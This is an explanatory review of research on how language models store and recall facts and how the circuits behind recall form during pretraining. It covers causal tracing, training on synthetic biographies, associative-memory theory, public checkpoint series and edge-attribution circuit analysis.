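# How factual recall forms and moves inside language models during pretraining

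## How a trained model recalls a fact, and how its training is followed

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, the long first phase of its training, it processes billions or trillions of words, and after every batch an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a finished model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and can complete thousands of other facts, so the weights must have acquired this information during training. Most research on factual recall has examined finished models to find where the information is stored and how it reaches the output. Newer research examines models during pretraining to find which of the parts used for recall appear first, whether the same parts carry a fact until training ends, and whether recall comes to involve more of the network.

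Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital, Paris. A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model recalls the fact if it ranks the attribute first among possible next words, or in some studies among the top ten. This narrow definition of knowledge suits facts such as capitals, owners and sports, and it lets experimenters change the subject while keeping the relation fixed, which many of the experiments require.

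### One prompt through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by turning each token into a vector. This vector, the hidden state, then goes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP layer processes each position separately. One matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function changes its values, and a second matrix converts the result back to the original size. The intermediate values are the neurons. Each component adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running total, which many papers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts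 the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

To complete the prompt, the model first has to combine the tokens of the subject's name. "France" is normally one token, but GPT-2 splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the last position can attend to all four tokens. At that position, the early and middle MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the hidden state, a process called subject enrichment. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves from "capital of" to the final position, "is". Attention heads at the final position in later layers then retrieve the matching attribute from the enriched subject state, a step called attribute extraction.

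Word order helps explain the enrichment step. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject comes before the relation, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The layers that process "Colosseum" therefore have no information about which attribute the prompt will need, so they can only add many at once.

### The experiments behind the account

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for studying how a trained model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the first run, they processed the statement normally and stored every activation. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they added the same noise but restored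 one hidden state from the first run, at one layer and one token position. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of the correct answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They then restored hidden states in low layers while freezing the MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those states help mainly because later MLP layers process them. Freezing attention in the same way showed no such pattern. Meng and colleagues also rewrote facts by changing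 the weights of one MLP layer, but later work found that where tracing locates a fact does not predict where an edit will succeed.

Causal tracing finds states that can restore the answer, but it shows less about how information travels from the subject to the prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced that route in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and as many for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of five or nine layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect in earlier layers. Relation information therefore reaches the final position before subject information,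 in prompts with either word order.

To see what the subject state contains by this point, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to it, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the American footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly half. It fell by about 88% when they zeroed the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers, and by less than 30% when they did the same to attention. The count is crude, and, as they acknowledge, applying the final matrix to a middle layer gives only an approximation, but these problems can't easily explain the large gap between the two drops.

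How the model extracts the attribute is less settled. For 68.2% of the prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in the attention output at the final position in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output. At extraction, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th in the subject state on average, so the attention heads did more than copy an answer that already ranked first there. Some heads seem to store part of the fact themselves, since the weights of a single head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the attribute in 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J.

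Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, place the lookup at the end of the prompt rather than at the subject. They studied "capital of France" prompts, mostly in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In that model, two heads carry the country's name to the final position, where a late MLP layer shifts the representation from "France" towards "Paris". The two accounts still overlap, because one of these heads also maps countries to capitals with its own weights. The main test used 15 countries, and they report that the mechanism generally held in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B. Both routes probably exist, in proportions that vary with the model and the relation.

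### The answer as a sum

The main point of *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) is that a model uses more than one route to recall a fact. Chughtai and colleagues worked mostly with Pythia-2.8b. They used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component adds directly to the logit of "Paris". This is possible because the hidden state is a running total and the step from it to the logits is nearly linear. They refined the technique to measure separately what a head takes from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens.

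They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They bring out the same attributes whatever the prompt requests: one still adds "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They raise many countries, or many capitals, almost regardless of the subject.
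- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP layers at the final position raise the whole category without favouring the correct member.

For the Colosseum, the subject side supports Italy and Rome, among others, and the relation side supports Italy, Spain and other countries. Only Italy gets support from both, so the model answers Italy, even if no single component ranks it first. The dataset was small and handwritten, with short prompts, so the proportions may not carry over to ordinary text. Even so, a half-trained model could have working relation heads, and answer every question about a capital with the name of some capital, well before it has the parts that pick the right one.

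### Do other model families work the same way?

Almost all the findings above come from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered facts. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token generally had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in some of these models it was larger than that of the MLP layers.

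A second test gave a conflicting result. Choe and colleagues restored the hidden state but held one module at its noisy value, choosing the layer where the module's effect was most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restored effect that this removed.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
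| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On these numbers, Qwen looks just like Llama. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test, because information can flow around one severed attention layer but not around an MLP layer. They then zeroed whole modules over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top tokens still related to the subject. In this test, blocking early attention substantially reduced that count in Qwen. They conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLP layers in Qwen-based models. The safer reading is that MLP layers matter in all four families and that Qwen also relies on early attention.

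The division between model families has exceptions. Losing early attention affected Llama-3.2-3B much as it affected Qwen, GPT-2 Large showed a sizeable attention effect, and one of the distilled Qwen models gave inconsistent results. The Qwen pattern persisted when Choe and colleagues used only single-token subjects, so the assembly of long names cannot be the whole explanation. They also compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size across models and found nothing that matched the difference, but they trained no models to test these factors. None of the 17 models comes from Pythia or OLMo, the two families on which most research into training depends.

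### Three meanings of "location"

The Qwen results are confusing partly because "the fact is in layer 5" can mean three different things.

Saying that a fact is present at some point in a model can mean that it can be read from the hidden state there, either with a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) or with the model's own final matrix. The model may not use this information. For example, "quarterback" can be read at the end of "Joe Montana" even if the prompt goes on to ask where he was born.

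It can mean that a component *contributes* to the answer. Direct logit attribution and other attribution scores measure this by estimating a component's effect on a prediction without retraining the model. Restoration in causal tracing roughly fits here too. It shows that a component's output can bring the answer back, which is weaker than showing that the model needs that component.

Or it can mean that the answer *depends* on the component, so that switching the component off (an ablation) lowers performance. Ablation misses components that have substitutes, and enrichment in finished models is partly redundant. It can also flag components unrelated to the fact, if removing them damages the model's processing generally.

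A head can pass one of these tests and fail another at the same checkpoint, so two studies of the same training run can correctly reach different conclusions about whether recall moved.

### The public checkpoint series

To study how recall develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Most developers release only the finished model. The main exceptions are EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Allen Institute for AI.

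EleutherAI's series is the older and more controlled. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every size on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data. One of their case studies found a change during training that the finished models alone would not show. About 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in the training text. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models largely lacked it.

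Pythia originally offered one run per size, so researchers could not tell whether a pattern was typical or an accident of the random seed. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five small sizes, varying both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Training followed much the same course each time, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss spiked. Pythia's larger models still have no repeat runs.

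The Allen Institute's models were trained on far more text. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released weights, data and training logs in *OLMo*. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) did the same in *OLMoE* for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of 64 small experts and a router picks 8 of them for every token, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 followed. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four sizes of OLMo 2, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives token counts for the 7B model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the checkpoint spacing for Olmo 3 7B. In the table, B and T stand for billions and trillions.

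| Series | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 300B | steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, five sizes, nine extra seeds each | 300B | as Pythia | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 2T and 2.46T | about every 1,000 steps (4B tokens) | Groeneveld and colleagues |
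| OLMoE | 6.9B, of which 1.3B active per token | 5.1T | every 5,000 steps (21B tokens) | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | about 4T in the main stage (7B) | first at 1B tokens (7B) | *Answering in the User's Variety*; *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | about 5.9T in the main stage (7B) | roughly every 4B tokens (7B) | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |

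The gaps between early checkpoints matter more than the total number of checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues saw Pythia models begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Earlier work had seen the first induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, at close to the same point. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000. By step 1,000, the 7B model has processed about 4 billion tokens. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives a figure of 8.4 billion for the 32B model. OLMoE's first trained checkpoint is at 21 billion tokens. Pythia is better for studying which parts of recall appear first, and so is a separate early series for OLMo 2 1B. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used that series, which has 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart,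 over the first 76 billion tokens.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training in stages, with changes of data and learning rate between them. Late in training, a shift across a stage boundary may therefore reflect the new text more than the additional training. Studies also rarely use all the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for instance, sampled about 20 per model from the first trillion tokens.

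### Measuring whether the parts stay the same

Suppose a researcher scores every neuron at two checkpoints and keeps the top 1% each time. The usual measure of how far the two sets agree is the Jaccard overlap, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of ten neurons share four, their union has sixteen members and J is 4/16, or 0.25, even though 40% of each set is also in the other. For sets of equal size, the shared fraction of each set is 2J/(1 + J). A J of 0.10 therefore means that about 18% of the neurons in the earlier checkpoint's set are also in the later one's, and that turnover, the share that has left the set, is about 82%.

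Whether 18% is a lot depends on how much overlap to expect by chance. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all, so a 1% set holds 3,072. Two such sets drawn at random would share about 31 neurons out of a union of 6,113, which gives a J of about 0.005. A J of 0.10 is twenty times that. For 10% sets, the random value rises to about 0.05, so a J of 0.10 is only twice the chance level.

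## Small models trained from scratch on invented people

Researchers cannot count exactly how often a fact appears in web training text, or how many related facts would let a model guess it. To control both, researchers write the training text themselves. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights on biographies of invented people and measured when the models began to recall facts about individual people.

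### The biographies

Zucchet and colleagues adapted a dataset design by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. A program draws each attribute's value at random from a fixed list. The lists include 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 fields and 500 companies. The default population is 64,000 people.

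A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order, and each sentence contains the full name. The name and the words that identify the attribute always come before the value, so a model that had fully learned the person's attributes could predict the value with certainty. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, training uses 20 of them and the test uses the other 5, so the model can't pass the test by repeating a memorised sentence.

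The facts are also atomic, meaning none follows from another. In the original dataset, a person's city depended on their employer, but Zucchet and colleagues removed that link.

Their standard model is an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). It trains for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, so each person appears about 32 times, in newly generated wording each time.

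### A loss that only the name can lower

A language model's loss on a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct continuation. The university in each biography has 200 equally likely values. A model that has learned the list but doesn't use the person's name gets its lowest average loss by giving each university a probability of 1/200. That loss is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Only the name carries information about the university, so a model with an average loss below 5.3 must be using the name. At a loss of 0.7, it typically gives the correct university a probability of about one half.

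Zucchet and colleagues average these values over the six attributes and call the result the no-knowledge baseline. With their lists, it is about 6.8 nats.

Training went through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the loss fell to the baseline. The model had learned which values go with which kind of sentence, so it expected some university after "received their education in", but had no idea which one.
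2. The loss then stayed at the baseline and accuracy stayed near zero.
3. Finally, the loss fell below the baseline, as the model began to connect people with their attributes.

The plateau lengthened almost linearly as the number of people increased from 4,000 to 256,000. This suggests that the model must encounter each person a certain number of times before it can leave the plateau. The same three phases appeared across different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes (up to 400 million parameters). They also appeared when a recurrent mechanism replaced attention, so the plateau is not unique to transformers.

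As a side effect of leaving the plateau, the model began to give wrong attributes, with some confidence, to people who never appeared in training. When Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 such people, these errors raised its loss above the baseline shortly after the plateau. The model was still less confident about them than about people in its training data.

### Borrowed attention

A model can change internally while its loss curve is flat. Zucchet and colleagues proposed that the plateau is the time the model needs to build attribute extraction.

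They argue that until extraction exists, the layers that should learn a fact get almost no useful training signal. Backpropagation, the method that calculates how each weight should change, sends the prediction error backwards along the same connections that carried information forwards. Suppose the model gets James Frida Zhu's field of study wrong. The error starts at the position just before "Statistics", but the layers that could store this fact act at the end of the name, so the error has to travel there through attention. If the predicting position gives the name 1% of its attention, a correspondingly small part of the error reaches the name. Most of it goes to words such as "holds a degree in", which are the same for everyone and don't help the model learn anything about Zhu.

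To test this, they trained new models with attention taken from an older one:

1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, among them steps 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.
2. They started a new model from the same initial weights.
3. For every training text, they ran one frozen reference checkpoint alongside the new model. At each layer, they replaced the new model's attention pattern (how strongly each position attends to each earlier one) with the checkpoint's pattern for the same text.
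4. The rest of the new model trained as usual.
5. They repeated this with each checkpoint and compared how quickly the new models learned.

With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Later checkpoints generally supplied better patterns, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau.

The exceptions were steps 500 and 1,000, whose attention patterns were significantly worse than those of an untrained model. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so the name gets a share by default. By step 500, the model has learned to attend to the words that identify the attribute, which is enough to reach the baseline but takes attention away from the name.

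Changing the attention removed the plateau, which is good evidence that attention causes it. But the experiment replaced every attention pattern in every layer, so it can't show which heads mattered. Zucchet and colleagues had only a correlation as evidence for that. Attention from the predicting position to the name was low at first and rose throughout the plateau, as their explanation requires.

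The mechanism that combines the tokens of a name appeared much sooner, within a few hundred training steps. The researchers suspect this is specific to their data. Each person has their own set of 20 training templates, so the full name helps the model predict which sentence comes next, long before it has learned any facts.

Another experiment shows that once a model has built the extraction route, it can use it for new people. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a subset of 128,000 people and then on everyone, for the usual 16,000 steps in total, and it reached 94.9% accuracy. To test whether leaving some people out would work as well, they also trained a model on only 83,000. That model recalled 97.7% of their attributes, which is equivalent to 63.3% for the full population, so the people added later must have benefited from what the first model had learned on the initial group. Making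 some people appear much more often than others also shortened the plateau.

### Which moves first, attention or the facts?

This explanation seems somewhat circular, because the facts can't form until the model attends to the name, but attending to the name is useless while it holds no facts. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out how training escapes this circularity in a toy model that can be solved mathematically. Its input is a series of T random vectors, each with d entries, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model has to learn both the matrix and which vector to attend to.

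At the start, attention is uniform and the model's matrix has nothing in common with the correct one. Attention gets no training signal at all, because attending to the right vector doesn't yet improve the output. The matrix does get a signal, though a weak one, since only 1/T of what it receives is relevant. It slowly starts to align with the correct matrix, this gives attention a reason to shift, and the shift strengthens the signal for the matrix. The loss hardly moves for a long time and then drops sharply. The time needed to escape is

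½ · T√d · ln(εT√d)

where the escape counts as complete when the loss has fallen to a fraction 1 − ε of its initial value. Longer inputs therefore mean longer plateaus, and if the relevant vector occurs B times in the input, the plateau is about B times shorter.

So the storage weights must move slightly before attention does, even if most of the storing happens afterwards. The toy model leaves out a lot, including any dependence of attention on what the tokens are. Two-layer transformers trained on a similar task also had a plateau and a sudden drop, but the plateau's length grew with T and d at different rates than in the toy model.

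### Facts as sums of outer products

The equations so far describe a single mapping. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses how a network can store many separate facts in one weight matrix, and in what order it learns them during training.

Give each input x a vector e_x of length 1, and each output y a vector u_y. The outer product of the two is a matrix that turns e_x into u_y. To store many facts, add up their outer products:

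W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ

where f(x) is the correct output for x. To look up France, multiply W by its vector:

W e_France = u_Paris + Σ u_f(x) (e_x · e_France)

The second sum, over every other input, is interference. If all the input vectors are at right angles to each other, the dot products are zero and the interference vanishes. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d such vectors, so the matrix can store only d facts. Random vectors are nearly at right angles, with dot products of around 1/√d. They cause some interference, but "Paris" can still get the highest score. Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of facts can then grow roughly with d², the number of entries in the matrix. For d = 512, that raises the limit from 512 facts to on the order of 262,000, before logarithmic factors that lower it. They proved a similar result for MLP layers.

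They then made the task more like recall. Each input contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the answer depends on both. A one-layer transformer can store the facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP layer, and in their experiments the models could substitute one for the other. The attention version is a theoretical construction of the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, in which only the correct answer gets support from both the subject and the relation.

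### Why the relation comes first

To analyse training, Nichani and colleagues needed a simpler model still:

- It has one attention head, without the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into shares, and no MLP layer.
- All token vectors are at right angles, which rules out the efficient storage just described.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the exact average loss. All weights start small and positive.
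- Every combination of subject and relation is equally common.
- There are far more subjects than relations: at least 8R√(2D), where R is the number of relations and D is the largest number of possible answers for any relation.

Under these conditions, the model provably passes through a stage in which its weights for subjects are still close to zero and its predictions match the typical answers for the relation. When asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. Later, the loss goes to zero.

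In a test run with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at ln 32 (about 3.5), paused at ln 8 (about 2.1), and then fell to zero. This pause is the no-knowledge baseline again, where the model gives the eight possible answers equal probability, whatever the subject. By the formula above, the proof needs at least 128 subjects here, so the order seems to hold well beyond the conditions the proof covers. A more realistic attention head, with softmax and random token vectors, also went through this stage.

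The relation comes first because it is more frequent, so its weights receive more training. In this run, each relation occurs in a quarter of the examples and each subject in only a sixteenth. A much larger imbalance of the same kind would explain why the biography model's attention went to the attribute words at steps 500 and 1,000.

Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, calculated how long each part takes in almost the same model. Under gradient flow, the ratio of the time to learn the subjects to the time to learn the relations grows as √(S/R), where S is the number of subjects and R is the number of relations. The ratio is about 2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations, and would be about 100 for 64,000 people and six attributes. Their formula also makes the time to learn the subjects almost proportional to S, in line with the biography experiments, where the plateau's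 length grows nearly linearly with the number of people.

Whether a model learns the relation or the subject first depends on the optimiser. Li and colleagues found that an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser now used for many large language models, learns both in about the same time. With an idealised Adam, the order depends on the choice of token vectors, and some choices put the subject first. The biography models were trained with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, and still learned the general statistics first. A model will therefore probably learn the relation first, but this isn't guaranteed. A large model trained with Muon might spend much less time giving plausible wrong answers.

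Experiments with other synthetic data show the same order. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) used 256 subjects with eight attribute types, and marked the type only by statistical patterns in the 80 filler tokens before the attribute. Their two-layer model first learned to give an attribute of the right type, and then the correct attribute for the subject. *Facts in Stats* (2025) also reports that models learn synthetic facts in stages.

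Theory has made less progress with realistic conditions. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) allowed random token vectors and limited data, and found that longer inputs require either more data or a larger model. But their analysis covers only three gradient steps, and their task has no relations, so it can't test the order.

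### The task does not decide where facts go

Zucchet and colleagues describe the model as filling its MLP layers with facts after it has built extraction, but the three phases would look the same from outside if the facts were stored elsewhere. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes an 8-layer transformer with no MLP layers that learned to recall very similar biographies perfectly, so its facts must be in the attention weights or the embeddings.

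Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found that their one-layer model relies on its embeddings to recall facts. The vector for a subject is roughly the sum of the vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP layer picks out the attribute that matches the relation. They then gave the subjects new embeddings suited to a completely different set of facts and kept the MLP layer frozen. The layer retrieved the new facts without further training, so it can't have been storing the old ones.

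Both models are small and artificial, and causal tracing in GPT-2 XL did point to MLP layers at the subject tokens. Still, a study of training has to locate the facts separately, because the shape of the loss curve doesn't show where they are stored.

Vasudeva and colleagues showed that a model can also store a fact but be unable to recall it in some prompt formats. After pretraining, their model recalled facts in the familiar format, but almost always failed when the prompt was a bare list such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," and it had to infer which attribute to give. They then finetuned it on such lists for half of the subjects. It succeeded on the other half too, even though the finetuning had taught it nothing about them, so those facts were already in the weights.

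### Does it help to train the read path first?

If a model can't learn new facts until it has a route that can read them, building that route early should speed up later learning. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary text in *What Should Data Teach?*. They trained two models with 350 million parameters from the same initial weights, on the same 3 billion tokens in different orders. One used the ordinary order, and the other began with 1.2 billion tokens of text chosen to develop the in-context copying that induction heads perform. Both models then trained on another 50 million tokens that mixed ordinary text with 1,280 new facts, each appearing 19 times.

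The table gives the loss on the answers to 640 of these facts, when the prompt contains only the question.

| | Ordinary order | Copying text first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the facts | 6.025372 | 5.995372 |
| After the facts | 4.426465 | 4.346465 |
| Improvement | 1.599 | 1.649 |

The model with the early copying text improved by 0.050 more, or about 3%. Chen and colleagues ran each order once and give no estimate of how much two runs would differ by chance. They also chose the facts from those the ordinary model had failed.

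The losses that Chen and colleagues report for these two models are probably not raw measurements. They have six decimal places, yet the two models differ by exactly 0.030000 before the facts and exactly 0.080000 after them. In all nine comparisons between the models (three tests at three stages), the difference is an exact multiple of 0.001, which would almost never happen with two separately trained models. This result is weak evidence until somebody repeats it.

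Even taken at face value, the test is indirect, because copying an answer from the prompt is a different operation from extracting it from the weights, although both depend on attention finding the right earlier token. The borrowed-attention experiment and the training on a subset of people are better evidence that a model learns facts faster once it has a working route.

Chen and colleagues also tracked which heads do the copying in a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They ranked its heads at each checkpoint. None of the leading heads at 0.3 billion tokens was among the top eight at the end of training, even though the model could still copy from its context.

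The test is harsh, because two random sets of eight from the model's 448 heads would usually have none in common. The result therefore can't distinguish complete turnover from a reshuffle in which the early heads slipped to tenth or twentieth place. The first ranking also came very early. In a pilot run, the copying route didn't pass all of their tests until 0.6 billion tokens, so some of the heads it ranked highest may never have been part of a working route. The result also covers only copying heads. Other researchers have studied turnover among the heads that recall facts, using the public checkpoints.

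### What invented people leave out

Real facts are rarely independent of each other. A surname can suggest a country, and a university can suggest a city, so a model trained on web text can be partly right about people it has learned little about. This leaves no clean baseline for separating recall from guessing, and performance may not plateau at such a baseline either.

Real people also differ greatly in how often they appear in text. In the main biography experiment, everyone appeared equally often, so all the facts depended on the same circuit and became learnable at about the same time. Plateaus were already shorter when some people appeared more often than others. On the web, where a few names are very common, the plateau could be very short, or there could be many small ones that are hidden in the average. Zucchet and colleagues expect plateaus in ordinary pretraining wherever a missing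 circuit is the main obstacle, but they present this as speculation.

The biography models were trained only on biographies. In web text, attending to names helps with many other tasks, such as working out who "she" refers to, so a model could form much of the extraction route before it has learned many facts. Other text also competes for the model's capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when synthetic biographies were a small share of the training mixture, longer training barely helped, and the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of that share. The nearly linear plateau therefore can't be used to predict how long a model takes to learn a rare fact from web text.

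These experiments are also short. The standard biography run processes at most about a billion tokens, fewer than Pythia had processed by step 1,000. Zucchet and colleagues averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, so they could track how extraction grew but not whether the same heads kept doing it. A trained model already has an extraction route when it receives new facts, so its parts may change in a different order.

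## New facts added to models already trained

In continued pretraining, researchers take a trained model and train it further on text about facts it has never seen. This costs far less than training a model from random weights, and the researchers know exactly which facts are new.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, used this approach to follow whole circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that largely reproduces its behaviour on one task. They wrote biographies of 50,000 people, giving each a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. About a fifth of the people had the names of real celebrities but invented attributes, and the rest were entirely fictional. Each person appeared in 1 to 27 biographies, and the corpus totalled about 10 million tokens. They then trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama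 and Phi-1.5 on it for 7 to 25 epochs (complete passes through the text).

### Scoring every connection

A circuit's connections are called edges. An edge runs from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one that reads its output. Activation patching can test an edge directly: run the prompt as usual, but let this one edge carry the signal from a prompt about somebody else, and see how much the answer suffers. Phi-1.5 has 886,597 edges, so doing this for each of them at every checkpoint would be hopeless. Ou and colleagues used an approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which gives an edge e from component u to component v the score

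S(e) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ is the output of u for the real prompt, such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of", and z′ᵤ is its output for a prompt with a different name. Without a subscript, z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The loss L is the logit of the other person's city minus the logit of the correct city.

The first factor is the change in u's output when the name changes. The second is how sensitive the loss is to v's input. A gradient taken at a single point can be misleading if the network responds weakly there, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over m points (five here) on the straight line from the wrong name's embeddings to the right one's. The product of the two factors estimates how much the loss would rise if the edge carried the wrong person's signal.

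At each checkpoint, Ou and colleagues kept a fixed number of edges with the largest absolute scores, enough to retain over 70% of the full model's performance. They ranked edges by absolute score, so a circuit can include edges that work against the correct answer. They tested each circuit on facts about other people by counting how often the first token of the correct attribute was among the top ten predictions.

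### Formation and optimization

They also measured how evenly importance is spread over a circuit's edges. Dividing each absolute score by the total gives shares P(e) that add up to one, and the circuit entropy is

H = −Σ P(e) ln P(e)

Four equally important edges have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If one of the four has 97% of the importance and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then slowly, which means that importance became concentrated on fewer edges. Ou and colleagues call the fast period the formation phase and the slow period the optimization phase. The entropy measure covers only the edges already chosen for the circuit.

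| Model | Parameters | Edges kept | Bend in entropy | Weight updates by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 8,000 of 32,491 | epoch 7 of 25 | about 550 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 20,000 of 231,877 | epoch 4 of 15 | about 630 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 50,000 of 742,996 | epoch 1 of 10 | about 310 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 50,000 of 886,597 | epoch 1 of 7 | about 630 |

Larger models finish the formation phase in far fewer epochs, but the update counts in the last column, estimated from the batch sizes that Ou and colleagues list, suggest that they don't learn much faster per update. GPT-2 Small trained with large batches and so made few updates per epoch, while Phi-1.5 made about eight times as many. Three of the four bends come after nearly the same number of updates. In the two larger models, the formation phase is also over after a single epoch, which leaves very little of it to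 study.

The circuits also grew steadily more similar to the final circuit, as measured by Jaccard overlap. By itself, this is weak evidence that they stabilized, because almost any drifting process gets closer to its endpoint, and two random circuits of GPT-2 Small's size would have an overlap of 0.14. The overlap also began to rise more slowly at about the point where the entropy curve bent, which is more informative.

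The best evidence for two phases is an experiment on GPT-2 Small. Ou and colleagues took the wiring (the list of edges) from four points in training: the start, just before the bend, just after it, and the end. They then ran every checkpoint with only the edges from each list, using the checkpoint's own weights. With all four lists, performance stayed flat during the formation phase and improved during the optimization phase. By the end, the two later lists performed on average 54% better than the two earlier ones. So the change in wiring mattered, but even the original wiring improved once the weights along it had changed enough.

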